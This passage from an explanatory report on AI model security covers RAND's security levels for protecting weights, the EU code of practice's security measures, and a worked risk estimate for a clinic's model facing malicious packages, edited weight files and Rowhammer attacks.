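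RAND then proposes five cumulative security levels, one for each kind of attacker. It places a measure against a particular attack method in the lowest level whose attacker could feasibly use that method. Level 3, for example, limits the number of queries per account and restricts staff to software interfaces that make copying the weights difficult. Level 4 adds confidential computing where it is available, and hardware that limits how fast data can leave the system.

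An output limit protects large models better than small ones. At one megabyte a second, an attacker would need about 23 days to steal a two-terabyte model. The clinic's model, which takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, would take less than four and a half hours.

In July 2026, RAND extended the approach to the techniques and know-how behind AI models. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) list 44 attack methods and five new security levels. Know-how can leak through a conversation or a glance at a screen, so their top priority is limiting how much of it any one person or system holds. The study supplements the 2024 one but doesn't add protection against altered weights.

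The EU's code for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. In its safety and security chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, ask developers of the models with the greatest risks to name the attackers they intend to stop. They then organise much of the protection by where the weights are:

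| Where the weights are | Main measures |
|---|---|
| In storage | A register of every copy, encryption, and alerts if someone copies weights to an unmanaged device |
| In transit | Encryption |
| In use | Decryption only into temporary memory, and TEEs with attestation "as appropriate" |
| Behind an interface | Security reviews, and limits on access and output |

Other measures include background checks on staff, independent security reviews, and checking training data for tampering. The code cites RAND's 2024 study as an example of relevant guidance. Its list of security measures doesn't mention ECC or checks on weights in memory, so a developer could adopt every listed measure and still miss a bit flip.

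The code also exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than one that anyone can download, or once the developer publishes the weights. These exceptions make sense for theft, but they also exclude the clinic's model, which anyone can copy but which must still give the right answer about chest pain.

The chapter dates from July 2025, and no revised version seems to have appeared. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that companies that have signed the code met EU officials in July 2026 to discuss how to implement it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission was due to begin enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026.

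### Likelihood and harm

A list of entry points gives Rowhammer and a malicious package one row each, which could suggest that they are equally important. The entry point doesn't show how likely an attack is, so the clinic needs other evidence to decide what to do first.

RAND's scores are the closest thing available, but they cover only the theft of weights, and there seem to be no comparable scores for changing them. They assume the target is an average technology company with basic security, and the experts disagreed strongly about side channels. Each score is for a single operation, so repeated attempts raise the overall risk. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 63%.

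The clinic could start with rough guesses. These figures are invented:

| Attack | Chance in a year | Cost if it happens | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious package | 1 in 100 | £500,000 | £5,000 |
| Edited weight file | 1 in 500 | £500,000 | £1,000 |
| Rowhammer by another customer | 1 in 20,000 | £200,000 | £10 |

On these figures, the clinic should begin with its packages. If exclusive use of a GPU costs an extra £3,000 a year, it isn't worth buying as a defence against Rowhammer. Even if an attack were 100 times as likely, the expected loss would be only £1,000. If it were 1,000 times as likely, the expected loss would be £10,000 and exclusive use would be well worth the price. Nobody knows the real probability well, so the clinic should reconsider if researchers find an easier attack or if someone uses Rowhammer on a GPU outside the laboratory.

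The clinic needs the entry points as well as the estimates. The estimates show that packages are the largest risk, but the clinic also has to know that ECC and a signed weight file don't protect against them, or it could spend its budget on the wrong control.

The entry point also partly indicates how much harm an attack could do, since a poisoned model lasts longer and reaches more people than a bit flip in one server's memory. But an attacker who enters through GPU memory might either crash the model, which staff would notice, or take over the page tables and change a few answers, which they might not. The second outcome could be much worse for the clinic, so it has to estimate the harm from each outcome separately.
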